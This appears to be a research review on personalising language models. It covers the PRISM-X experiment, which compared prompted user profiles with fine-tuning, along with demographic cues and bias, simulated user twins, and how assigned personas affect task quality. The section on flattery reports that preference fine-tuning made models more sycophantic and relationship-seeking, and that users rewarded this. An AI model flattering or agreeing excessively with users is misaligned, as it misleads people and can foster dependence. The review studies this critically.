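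Each participant held four conversations: one on any topic, one about their values, one about something controversial and one about their emotional wellbeing. They typed an opening message, saw four anonymous replies side by side and picked a favourite. After talking to all four models for at least two minutes, they ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each.

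### Pooled and per-user training

Preference fine-tuning uses pairs of replies to the same message $x$, where $y_1$ is the reply someone preferred and $y_2$ is the one they liked less. The pooled model used a common method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let $\pi_0$ be the model before this training and $\pi$ the model during it. For each pair, DPO computes a margin:

$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}.$$

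The margin is positive if training has made the preferred reply more probable relative to the other one. DPO adjusts the weights to reduce the loss $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant, here 0.5. If the probability of the preferred reply doubles and that of the other halves, the margin rises from 0 to $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.41. Further increases in the margin reduce the loss by less and less, which helps keep the model from moving too far from where it started.

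The per-user method comes from *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024), and one of its inventors, Liu Leqi, also worked on PRISM-X. The model receives the vector for user $u$ in front of the message, so the margin now depends on the user and becomes $m(u)$. The loss for one pair is

$$-\alpha\log\sigma\big(\beta\,m(u)\big) - (1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(\beta\,m(u_0)\big).$$

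Here $u_0$ is a generic user whose vector is trained on everyone's ratings. Kirk and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives equal weight to fitting the individual and fitting people in general. A user with no ratings in the training data gets the generic vector, so the model still works for them but isn't personalised. Everyone in PRISM-X had their own vector, so the experiment didn't test how well the generic one works.

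This is close to the speaker vectors that Li and colleagues trained on Twitter conversations in 2016, except that it learns from ratings instead of a person's own words. Unlike fine-tuning on one character's lines, it needs only one network for everybody. The input for each user takes up the space of ten tokens, but it is a weighted mixture of ten components that all users share, so only the ten weights are specific to the person. That is a very small profile, although 45 ratings may not support a much larger one.

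### What people preferred

The odds ratios in the table compare how often participants put each model first with how often they put the plain model first. The odds ratios and the last two columns are adjusted for technical failures.

| Model | Favourite first reply | Odds ratio, first reply | Odds ratio, ranked first after talking | Rating compared with plain model | Weekly price compared with plain model |
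|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted profile | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.80 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.60 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Per-user fine-tuning | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.70 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |

The models rank in the same order on every measure, and each model's difference from the plain one is statistically significant but modest. In head-to-head comparisons based on the rankings, the per-user model beat the plain one 59% of the time, and the plain model beat the prompted one 57% of the time. Participants bid an average of $2.96 for a subscription and learned afterwards that they could not buy one.

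Per-user training added little to pooled training. The per-user model won only 51% of their head-to-head comparisons, which is indistinguishable from a tie. Its average rating was 1.5 points higher, which Kirk and colleagues report as statistically significant, but this gap depends on how they handled technical failures. The pooled model was more likely than the others to produce no reply, and failing on the first message lowered a model's rating by about 56 points. The main analysis adjusts for these failures statistically. When the researchers instead removed the affected conversations, the gap shrank to 0.9 points, and when they removed every participant who had seen a failure, it shrank to 0.4. Both of these smaller gaps could easily be due to chance. The per-user model's lead in first choices was more robust to the same checks, but it was only borderline significant to begin with.

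Kirk and colleagues suggest that the gain may have been small because pooled training already adapts to users indirectly. People who want different kinds of answers often ask different kinds of questions, so the model can learn which style suits which message. Participants may also have raised the same topics as two years earlier, they add. The settings may have limited the gain too, since each person had only ten weights and half of the loss concerned the generic user.

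Without the pooled model, the benefit of personalisation would have looked much larger. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) infers a user's preferences from ten responses, and people preferred the adapted answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. A comparison with the default model can't separate the effect of adapting to the individual from the effect of giving everyone better answers.

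Participants could not reliably tell which models had information about them. When asked how likely each model was to know their preferences, they rated the pooled model 9.4 points higher than the prompted one, although only the prompted model had their profile. In 79% of cases, the first reply they liked best was also the one they found most personalised. Asking users whether a chatbot feels personal may therefore mostly measure whether they like it.

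### Demographics, summaries and model size

Kirk and colleagues report average ratings of 52 for the profile with demographics alone, 59 for the profile with the summary, and 65 for per-user fine-tuning. If these figures are right, adding the summary raised the prompted model's rating by seven points, to the same level as the plain model's.

The paper's own regression contradicts this. It shows a difference of only 0.9 points between the two kinds of profile, which is not significant, while the model with 70 billion weights scored 6 points lower than the one with 8 billion. The figures of 52 and 59 fit the two model sizes much better than the two profiles, so they may be mislabelled. The regression also breaks the results down in more detail, so it is safer to conclude that the richer profile made little or no difference. This is surprising, because that profile included the participant's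 own account of what they wanted.

The effect of model size also matters for interpreting the lower ratings of the prompted models. The regressions imply ratings of about 58 for the smaller prompted model, 52 for the larger one and 59 for the plain model. If the plain model did have 8 billion weights, adding a profile to the same model lowered its rating by only about one point. Most of the average drop of 3.6 points would then come from the participants who had the larger model. The experiment had no plain model with 70 billion weights, so it can't show whether the profile contributed to the larger prompted model's low ratings.

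Prompting also takes more computation to run. The demographic profile took 175 tokens on average and the one with the summary 581, while the learned vectors took the space of 10. The prompted profiles therefore added an average of 38 times as many tokens, which the model has to process whenever it replies. This comparison leaves out training and collecting the ratings. However, a written profile has the advantage that the user can read and correct it.

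Participants' views on the two approaches were closer to the results than to current practice. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the acceptability of personalisation at an average of 76 when it used their stated preferences, 73 when it used their ratings, 64 when it used their chat history and 61 when it used their demographics.

### Shorter replies

The prompted model also wrote less. Its first replies averaged 262 characters (roughly 45 words in English), compared with 306 (roughly 50 words) for the plain model and 355 (roughly 60 words) for the fine-tuned ones. All the models were instructed to answer in about 50 words.

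Participants preferred longer replies. Each additional 100 characters multiplied the odds that they would choose a first reply by 1.57. The prompted model's replies were 44 characters shorter than the plain model's, which on its own would multiply the odds by $1.57^{-0.44} \approx 0.82$. The actual odds ratio was 0.80, so length can account for nearly all of the reduction.

Kirk and colleagues repeated the main analyses with length as an additional factor. Each cell below gives the result before and after the adjustment:

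| Model | Odds ratio, first reply | Odds ratio, ranked first | Rating compared with plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted profile | 0.80 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 1.00 | −3.6 → −2.0 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 1.31 → 1.02 | 1.60 → 1.19 | +4.3 → +2.5 |
| Per-user fine-tuning | 1.46 → 1.14 | 1.70 → 1.19 | +5.8 → +3.3 |

The penalty for prompting disappeared from the choices and rankings. In the ratings it fell by almost half but remained significant.

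The per-user model kept a significant advantage over the plain model on all three measures, and Kirk and colleagues take this as a sign that adapting to individuals has benefits beyond longer text. But the pooled model also kept an advantage in the rankings and ratings, and it exactly equalled the per-user model in the rankings. Only the participants' first choices give much evidence of a benefit from individual training.

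Adjusting for length helps to explain the prompted model's penalty, but the penalty is still real. A profile that includes a preference for concise answers, like the retired man's, could have caused the model to write less. If so, the profile led to replies that participants liked less. Both prompted versions also included an instruction to tailor "tone and content" to the user, which the plain model did not have. As with Kamruzzaman and colleagues' ratings, the effect of the facts can't be separated from the effect of the wording around them.

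The results therefore show that these profiles, in these prompts, brought no benefit that people could notice, while training on ratings did. They don't support a general claim that profiles harm answers. The 50-word limit may have contributed to the lack of benefit, because a short reply leaves little room to use a profile. Knowing that someone is a nurse, for example, should matter more in a long explanation of a drug's side effects than in a two-sentence reply.

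### Flattery, friendliness and detail

To find out what else fine-tuning had changed, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on four traits. Sycophancy means flattery and excessive agreement. Relationship-seeking means behaving like a friend rather than a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. Specificity is concrete detail suited to the user, and opinionatedness is willingness to take a clear position.

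The second column shows how much higher the two fine-tuned models scored than the other two. The third shows how many points a participant's rating rose for each extra point on the trait, with length and the other traits held constant.

| Trait | Change with fine-tuning | Effect on rating per point |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.9 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.3 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.1 |
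| Opinionatedness | −0.11 | none |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough idea of how much each trait contributed. The fine-tuned models' ratings were about 7 points above those of the other two models. Greater specificity would account for about 2.2 of these points, extra length for 1.9, sycophancy for 1.1 and relationship-seeking for 0.7. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the traits caused the higher ratings. But they suggest that specificity contributed at least as much to the difference as sycophancy and relationship-seeking combined.

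The flattery is still a reason for caution. The per-user model was the most sycophantic and averaged only 3.1 out of 10, but training had made it more sycophantic, people rewarded that, and further rounds of ratings and training could increase it. Kirk and colleagues worry that users may become emotionally dependent or come to expect agreement. Their participants spent a few minutes with each model, so the experiment can't show whether either happens.

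The increase in sycophancy seems to come mostly from preference training in general, because the pooled model also became more sycophantic, even though it had no information about individual users. Personalisation could in principle make the problem worse, since a model given a user's opinions can tailor its answers to agree with them.

### Newer models with more personal information

The experiment used models from 2024 with 8 to 70 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence about the best current models, which follow complicated instructions better. Kirk and colleagues say that prompting probably works better with leading models, and that they had not optimised their prompts.

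*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5. Its 87 participants extracted a profile, preferences and recent questions from their ChatGPT accounts, and added events from the past month. A model then answered each question twice, once with nine of these "memories" in its prompt and once with none. The participants compared the two answers without being asked to favour the more personal one.

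| Condition | Preferred answer with memories | Preferred answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.2, where relevant | 44.1% | 34.9% | 21.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, where relevant | 30.7% | 59.5% | 9.8% |
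| Claude Opus 5, where relevant | 48.1% | 36.5% | 15.4% |

Personal information gave no consistent benefit, even with much stronger models and far more detail than age and employment. People liked the memories less the harder the prompt pushed the model to use them. The choice of model may have mattered even more than the prompt. Memories seem to have harmed Gemini's answers and perhaps helped those of the other two models, although each of these three rows rests on only about 90 judgements if the conditions were evenly divided.

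For each participant, a language model chose 15 test questions out of 100, picking those where the memories made the two answers differ most. In ordinary use, most answers would change less, so both the gains and the losses would be smaller.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, reached a similar result with models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They built profiles from real conversations in a public chat log. Human judges found the personalised answers no better than generic ones in 54.6% of cases. The judges were not the users in the log, so they may have missed benefits those users would have noticed.

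Part of the problem was that the profiles contained errors. In one case, the model recorded that the user "is learning French" after a single request for a translation. In another, it recorded five years of marketing experience from a fictional cover letter as a fact about the user. Models also judged 20% to 40% more profile items relevant to a question than people did. GPT-4o's summaries in PRISM-X could contain similar errors about users, since it had to infer people's tastes from a few dozen choices.

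In both of these studies, language models acting as judges favoured personalised answers more than people did. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gave one such judge the user's memories and asked which answer the user had strongly preferred. The judge was right 59.6% of the time, close to the accuracy of always guessing the more common choice. Developers who rely on such judges could conclude that a profile helps when users would disagree.

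### Simulated participants

Researchers often replace users, as well as judges, with language models. Kirk and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o each participant's demographics, values and statement about AI behaviour, then having this "twin" take the same experiment. In one version, the twin read the participant's real conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations on the same general topics before ranking the models.

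They compared each twin's ranking with the participant's using Kendall's tau. Four models make six pairs. If the two rankings agree on the order of $C$ pairs and disagree on $D$, then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{6}.$$

If a participant ranks the models A, B, C, D and the twin ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. Identical rankings score 1, and random rankings average 0.

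| Ranking compared with the participant's | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | Right favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| Twin with its own conversations | 0.11 | about 56% | 32.3% |
| Twin reading the real conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| Participant's own ratings | 0.57 | about 79% | 68.8% |

The last row compares the ranking each person gave with the order implied by their ratings of the same conversations. People were not fully consistent even within a few minutes, so no simulation could be expected to reach 1. The limit is probably lower over longer periods. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their comparisons after three days, they preferred the same answer 68% of the time, and the twins did poorly even by that standard.

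The twins' overall results were much better. Kirk and colleagues estimated each model's general popularity from the twins' rankings and from the participants' rankings, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.98 or higher. Each set contains only four numbers, however, so the correlation is less impressive than it sounds. The twins that read the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the per-user one, reversing the participants' order in the comparison that matters most for personalisation.

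A simulation that reproduces people's general tastes can get the average right and still get individuals wrong. The twins rewarded length, specificity and sycophancy about as strongly as the participants did, which would be enough to rank the fine-tuned models first even if GPT-4o ignored the profiles. Kirk and colleagues report no version without a profile, so it is unclear how much of the tau of 0.22 came from the profiles.

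The order in which GPT-4o read the conversations also affected its choices. It ranked the first model best in 33.8% of cases and the last in 15.0%. When it held the conversations itself, the figures were 44.9% and 7.2%. The participants' choices were spread much more evenly, with between 23% and 29% for each position. Because the order was random, this bias cancels out in the overall ranking, but it adds errors to the predictions for individuals. Averaging each twin's rankings over several orders would probably improve these predictions.

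The twins also made unconvincing users. GPT-5.4 gave their messages 2.3 out of 10 for naturalness, compared with 7.3 for the participants' messages. The twins also repeated details from their profiles, much like the film characters who recited their biographies, and scored 3.6 for this, compared with 1.4 for the participants. Many of the twins discussed remote work or universal basic income, while the participants also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. The twins' messages were far more like one another than the participants' were, especially in the conversations about emotional wellbeing.

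These differences changed how the tested models behaved. The models were 0.4 points more sycophantic and 1.3 points more opinionated with simulated users than with real participants. A fine-tuned model tended to respond with more flattery when a real participant became more flattering, but with less when a twin did. A developer who tested for sycophancy only with simulated users could therefore miss how it builds up in conversations with people.

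## The same attribute conveyed by name, by statement or by chat history

The prompted profiles in PRISM-X stated facts about the user outright. In ordinary use, a chatbot often has only indirect evidence of such facts. A user who never writes "I'm a nurse from Ireland" may still sign off as Siobhán, or may have asked yesterday how to sleep after a night shift. Researchers use the term "cue" for anything in the input that points to an attribute. A statement is an explicit cue, while names and earlier conversations are implicit ones.

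Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, tested whether a model's answers depend on which cue it receives. They used ten personas, each defined by a single attribute: three genders (female, male and non-binary), four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and three age groups (18 to 34, 35 to 54, and 55 or over). They conveyed each persona in six ways:

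- a statement in the user's message, such as "I am Hispanic"
- a statement in the system prompt
- a name in the user's message
- a name in the system prompt
- an earlier chat between a real member of the group and a chatbot, taken from PRISM
- an earlier chat in which a language model played the user

Each cue had five versions per persona. The names came from North Carolina voter records. For the non-binary persona, Weeber and colleagues used names equally common among men and women, which are a weak cue that someone is non-binary.

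The models were two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, plus GPT-4o-mini. They answered each of 1,666 questions three times for every version of every cue and three times with no persona, giving about 10.5 million responses in total.

Five hundred of the questions came from *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025). They cover medicine, law, salaries, politics and eligibility for government benefits, and the answers should not depend on who is asking. For example, a doctor checked the medical questions, and the salary questions already give the job, location, education and experience. The other questions included medical claims to judge as true or false, requests to write about political issues, and posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong.

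### Similar answers, different gaps

The cues led to similar answers overall. Weeber and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the results for each pair of cues, where 1 means that the results come in the same order. Correlations between different models were lower, from 0.68 to 0.88.

However, these correlations are a poor measure of gaps between groups. A model recommends a higher salary for a software engineer than for a museum educator whatever the cue, and differences of this kind largely determine the correlation. Every pair of cues correlated above 0.98 on salaries, which Weeber and colleagues take to mean that the cues have little impact on them. But salaries also had a large age gap that appeared only with explicit statements. Models recommended $7,849 more to users who said they were 55 or over than to those who said they were under 35. With real chat histories,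 the older group got $177 less, a difference that was not significant.

The table gives some of the largest gaps, averaged over the seven models. An asterisk marks a statistically significant one.

| Comparison | Statement in user's message | Statement in system prompt | Real chat history | Name in system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical: told to seek care, 55+ minus 18–34 | +13.1 points* | +10.5* | +0.3 | +0.8 |
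| Medical: told to seek care, Black minus White | +8.9 points* | +5.3* | +1.3* | +0.2 |
| Legal: favourable advice, Black minus White | +4.9 points* | +2.0 | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Salary: 55+ minus 18–34 | +$7,849* | +$5,286* | −$177 | +$78 |
| Political: liberal answer, non-binary minus male | +4.2 points* | +3.8* | +0.7 | 0.0 |

The eight sets of questions and three kinds of attribute make 24 cases in which the groups could differ. Statements in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of them, real chat histories in 9, and names in the system prompt in 1. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model treats a fact in the user's message as relevant to the answer even when it is irrelevant to the question.

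Some gaps also changed direction. On the Reddit disputes, models agreed with the forum's verdict 4.0 points more often for White users than for Black users when the message stated the user's race. With real chat histories, they agreed 1.2 points less often for White users. Both differences were significant.

The results for chat histories are less certain than their marked statistical significance implies, because each persona had only five conversations. The significance test treats thousands of answers as independent, although they share those few histories. A difference between two groups could therefore come from the topics ten people happened to discuss.

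One of the medical questions illustrates how the choice of cue can change a researcher's conclusion. Gemma 3 27B answered yes when it had no persona. With a persona, it answered as follows:

| Cue | Female | Non-binary | Male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement in system prompt | No | Yes | No |
| Statement in user's message | No | No | No |
| Name in system prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Name in user's message | No | No | Yes |
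| Real chat history | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generated chat history | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A researcher who used names to convey gender would conclude that men and women get different medical advice. When users state their gender in the message, the advice changes but is the same for every gender, and when the chat history conveys it, the advice doesn't change. These results come from a single question, and the models' wording is partly random, so they are only an illustration.

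### Control and realism

One possible reason implicit cues have a weaker effect is that models don't connect them with the attribute. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, asked three models to identify the user's race from prompts with different cues. GPT-5.2 identified Black users in 99.3% of prompts that stated their race, but in only 8.6% to 35.6% of prompts with a name, depending on the list of names. For chat histories, the rate was below 2% for all three models.

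A cue can change a model's answers even when the model doesn't recognise the attribute. One of the three models, OLMo 2, never identified users as Black from questions written in African American English, yet it had the largest differences in answers between that dialect and standard English. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, the racial group that fared better under one cue fared worse under another, by margins too large to be chance.

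Explicit statements are useful for testing because they are easy to control. If two prompts differ only in the word "Black" or "White", a consistent difference in the answers must come from that word. But few people state their race before asking about blurred vision, so such a test can find gaps that most users would never encounter. Weeber and colleagues found no significant difference with real chat histories in 15 cases, but in 12 of those they found a significant difference with at least one other cue.

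Real conversations are more natural, but they also differ in length, style and subject, any of which could affect the model's answer. Weeber and colleagues therefore recommend testing with several cues. Explicit statements still matter for assistants that store facts about their users, because these assistants may turn a single remark into a statement included in every later prompt.

### Topics in the chat history

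Kearney and colleagues reported strong effects of identity from chat histories alone. They put each of about 8,000 PRISM conversations before each question and compared the answers across groups. In some subject areas, the two models they tested gave statistically significantly different answers to Black and White users on more than half of the questions. But with so many conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. They also selected the medical and legal questions on which each model was most uncertain, where a small influence is most likely to change the answer.

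Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* to measure how large the differences were. They used the PRISM conversations and 26,521 more from the Community Alignment Dataset, with 50 questions in each of the five subject areas and three models of 8 to 27 billion weights. Where groups differed significantly in recommended salary, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. In the other four areas, the largest gap was 4.9 percentage points, or about 2.5 questions out of 50. Results for individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000 or 50 percentage points.

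Group averages always vary less than individuals, so that contrast doesn't prove that identity is unimportant. A better test compares pairs of users who share a group, a topic, both or neither. The table gives the average difference between the salaries that Gemma 3 12B recommended to two PRISM users:

| | Same group | Different group |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topic | $1,678 | $1,681 |

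Two users who share both a topic and a group still get recommendations about $1,500 apart. A change of topic adds $173 to $184 to that difference, while a change of group adds only $3 to $14. Much of the $1,500 may come from details of the conversation that PRISM's 22 broad topics don't capture.

The Community Alignment Dataset allows a finer comparison, because Neplenbroek and colleagues could treat each of its 560 preset opening messages as a topic. A regression that included these topics, the users' attributes and many linguistic features explained 77.5% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations. Topics were the strongest predictors. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher recommendations, and those about budgets or job searches led to lower ones. Some connections are harder to explain, such as a tendency to advise people to see a doctor after they had talked about pets.

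Groups of users can get different answers from a model because they talk about different topics. Younger PRISM users talked more about looking for work, which helps explain why models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. This can happen without the models guessing the users' age. Kimi K2.6, a larger model, was poor at guessing attributes from PRISM conversations. It did better than always choosing the most common answer for only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency.

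Neplenbroek and colleagues overstate their results when they call topic the primary driver of demographic bias. Adding topic to the regressions reduced the influence of users' attributes by only about 14%. This figure may understate the role of topics that people choose freely, since it also covers the Community Alignment Dataset, where most participants had to start from a set message. Even so, topic explains the differences between conversations much better than it explains the small gaps between groups.

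### Written profiles and the loss of individual differences

The opposite problem is that a model may give everyone in a group much the same answer. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, looked for this in predictions of 1,000 people's answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. Seven models answered 55 questions for each person under three conditions:

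- no information about the person
- a written profile with age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status
- a conversation of up to five turns about careers or investments, in which GPT-5 played the person

Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy by correlating each person's real answers with the predicted ones. To measure the loss of individual differences, they calculated how often the predictions were closer to the group's typical answers than the person's own answers were. Let $h_u$ be the answers of person $u$, $m_u$ the model's predictions for them, and $c_u$ the median answers of their group, such as people of the same age. The homogenisation rate is

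$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\lVert m_u-c_u\rVert < \lVert h_u-c_u\rVert\,\big],$$

where the double bars mean distance and the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality is true and 0 otherwise. For a single question, suppose the group's median is 5, the person answered 9 and the model predicted 6. The prediction is closer to the median than the real answer is, so it counts towards $H$. When Zhong and colleagues replaced the model's predictions with the answers of another random member of the group, the rate was about 50%, and they use this as the human baseline.

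In the table, the rates are averages over the six attributes, and the figures for conversations are averages over the two subjects.

| Model | Accuracy: no information | Profile | Conversation | Homogenisation: profile | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
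| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% |

The profile made five of the seven models more accurate, and six of the seven had homogenisation rates above 50%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles improve accuracy by replacing individuals with stereotypes. The average homogenisation rate fell from 66.2% with profiles to 43.8% with conversations, which they interpret as a partial recovery of individuality.

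However, the 50% baseline is a poor target. A perfect predictor would score 0%, because its predictions would never be closer to the median than the person's real answers. A model given only six facts about someone can't predict where that person departs from the group, so its safest guess is near the middle. Good statistical guesses therefore normally have a high rate, and the harm comes when a developer treats them as the person's own opinions.

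Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times to check whether predictions moved towards the person's own group. For five models, the real labels gave a significantly higher rate than the shuffled ones on all six attributes, but the difference may be small. The rate for Qwen2.5 72B was on average 5.4 standard deviations above the shuffled rates, which is only six or seven percentage points if the shuffled rates vary about as much as they would with 1,000 independent cases. Most of the model's 83.2% rate would then reflect a general shift towards middling answers.

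The evidence that conversations preserve individuality is weaker still. GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate fell by 48 points, but its accuracy also fell, to below its level with no information. Its predictions moved away from the group's median without getting closer to the person, which random errors could also cause. Zhong and colleagues also measured how much predictions varied among people in the same group. For six of the seven models, predictions varied less with conversations than with profiles, so by this measure conversations preserved fewer individual differences.

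The conversations also included explicit cues. In one, the simulated user begins by saying they are 57, work in a clerical job and live in Serbia, and gives their level of education. The instructions changed too, from asking the model to tailor its answer to the user to asking it to adopt the user's perspective. In another test, using 80 real PRISM conversations, predictions were significantly farther from the group's typical answers for three of four models. That test measured only distance from the group, so it can't show whether the predictions were closer to what the individual users believed.

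### Useful adaptation and unjustified difference

Some differences between groups are justified. If someone asks whether to take an iron supplement just in case, a useful answer might suggest that a woman who menstruates have her level checked, since low iron is more common in this group, and tell a man that he probably doesn't need the supplement. The extra $7,849 in salary for older users, however, is unjustified, because the question already gives the experience and education that should determine the salary.

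The iron example comes from *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models that take speech as input. The paper counts adaptation as desirable only when the user asks for it. This makes the two kinds of difference easy to separate in a test, but it is stricter than many users would want. A woman who asks about iron would probably welcome the relevant advice without having to ask for a personal answer.

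The medical gaps are harder to classify than the salary gap. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea can be signs of a heart attack in women, though they would not be an emergency for most men. But the doctor had checked that the answers to these questions should not depend on the user's demographics, so a 13-point gap by age is still hard to justify.

In the speech experiments, the models adapted to the speaker more accurately when a written label stated the attribute, but they also stereotyped more. When the instructions asked for an answer suited to the speaker's gender, the models picked the right one of two options about 58% of the time from the voice alone, and about 97% when the prompt also stated the gender. In a separate test, the models chose how a speaker's remarks should continue, without being asked to adapt to the speaker. One option fitted a stereotype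 about the speaker's age, such as older people being forgetful or bad with technology, and another contradicted it. Stating that the speaker was elderly raised the share of stereotyped choices by an average of 20 percentage points.

The models sometimes recognised an attribute from the voice but responded to it less than when the prompt stated it. Qwen3-Omni correctly classified 88% of elderly speakers when asked about their age, but it chose the stereotyped continuation for them 53% of the time from the voice alone and 85% of the time when the prompt stated that the speaker was elderly.

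## Assigned professions and how well tasks are done

A profile can describe the model instead of the user. People often begin a request with a role, such as "answer as a cardiologist", hoping for the answer a cardiologist would give. Such a profile usually has only one field, the profession. For film characters, this field was easy to collect and helped predict their lines. But it is much easier for a model to sound like a cardiologist than to do a cardiologist's work.

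In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how assigned professions affect how well models do tasks. Most models gave more expert detail when assigned a role, but all the models became much worse at following explicit instructions.

### Real requests with and without the role

Ji and colleagues searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for requests in which the user had given the model a role. They wrote each request with and without the role, and discarded requests that depended on it. This left about 1,340 pairs for each of eight models. In one pair, the user asks for Python code to detect and prevent sepsis in patients with brain and spinal injuries, and the version with the role adds only "as a data scientist".

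Both versions also contained the same one to three rules that a program could check, such as using no commas, writing exactly eight sentences or ending with a fixed phrase. A reply passed only if it followed every rule. Since the check required no judgement, it couldn't favour a particular style of answer.

For other qualities, a language model read the request without the role and wrote three to seven yes-or-no questions about each quality. A judge, Qwen3.5 397B, then answered the same questions about both replies. If $p$ is the share of questions answered yes, the score is

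$$s = 1 + 4p,$$

so it runs from 1 to 5. The main qualities were:

- expert depth, such as weighing trade-offs and noticing unusual cases
- completeness, meaning that a plan, table or program is ready to use
- correctness of the claims about the subject
- avoiding unsupported specifics, such as statistics, citations or institutions with no basis in the request

The judge did not look anything up, so an unsupported statistic could still be true.

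Qwen3.5 397B also played the user and continued each conversation for up to five turns. Its follow-up questions depended on the earlier replies, so only the first requests in each pair of conversations are strictly matched. The later turns can show how a role affects the course of a conversation, but not how it changes the answer to a particular question.

The rule check seems to avoid this problem. Ji and colleagues analysed about 33,000 rule checks, which matches one check per rule in each conversation, and adjusted for the length of the first reply. The instruction-following results therefore probably come from first replies alone.

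### Gains and costs by model

The middle three columns show the change when a role is assigned, as a percentage of five points. The last column shows the share of replies that followed all the rules, first without a role and then with one.

| Model | Expert depth | Completeness | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Followed all rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | +19.8 | +13.7 | −2.5 | 76.9% → 52.4% |
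| Qwen3.5 9B | +18.5 | +12.5 | −1.6 | 80.3% → 53.4% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | +19.6 | +12.5 | 0.0 | 80.3% → 53.2% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.7 | 84.5% → 55.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.9 | 78.4% → 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −1.0 | 74.9% → 58.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.6 | 89.4% → 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.8 | 89.0% → 58.9% |

An increase of 19.8 is about one point on the scale. Because the lowest possible score is 1, this means the share of questions the judge answered yes to rose by about 25 percentage points.

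Differences in starting score don't explain why some models gained so much more than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started with almost the same depth score as Qwen3.5 397B (3.26 against 3.24) and gained nothing. Llama started far lower, at 1.99, and barely improved.

A Qwen model judging Qwen models could also be biased, so Ji and colleagues had three other models judge 200 of Qwen3.5 397B's pairs. All three gave higher scores for depth and completeness with the role, but Claude Opus 4.8 put the gain in depth at only 0.05 points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash put it at 0.37. The original judge's figure was 0.35 for these 200 pairs but 0.96 for the full set. That difference is far too large to come from random sampling, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Human ratings support using a model as judge, since three people who rated 100 pairs agreed with the model about as often as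 with each other.

Two of the judges found the answers slightly more correct with the role, and two found them slightly less correct, so there is no firm evidence that a role made the content more accurate.

Assigning a role most clearly harmed instruction following, which fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. The share of replies that followed all the rules dropped from between 75% and 89% without a role to between 52% and 60% with one. It is surprising that such different models scored so similarly with a role, and it might mean that they all failed on the same requests. If so, a flaw in how some requests were rewritten could account for part of the drop. Comparing which requests each model failed would help to settle this.

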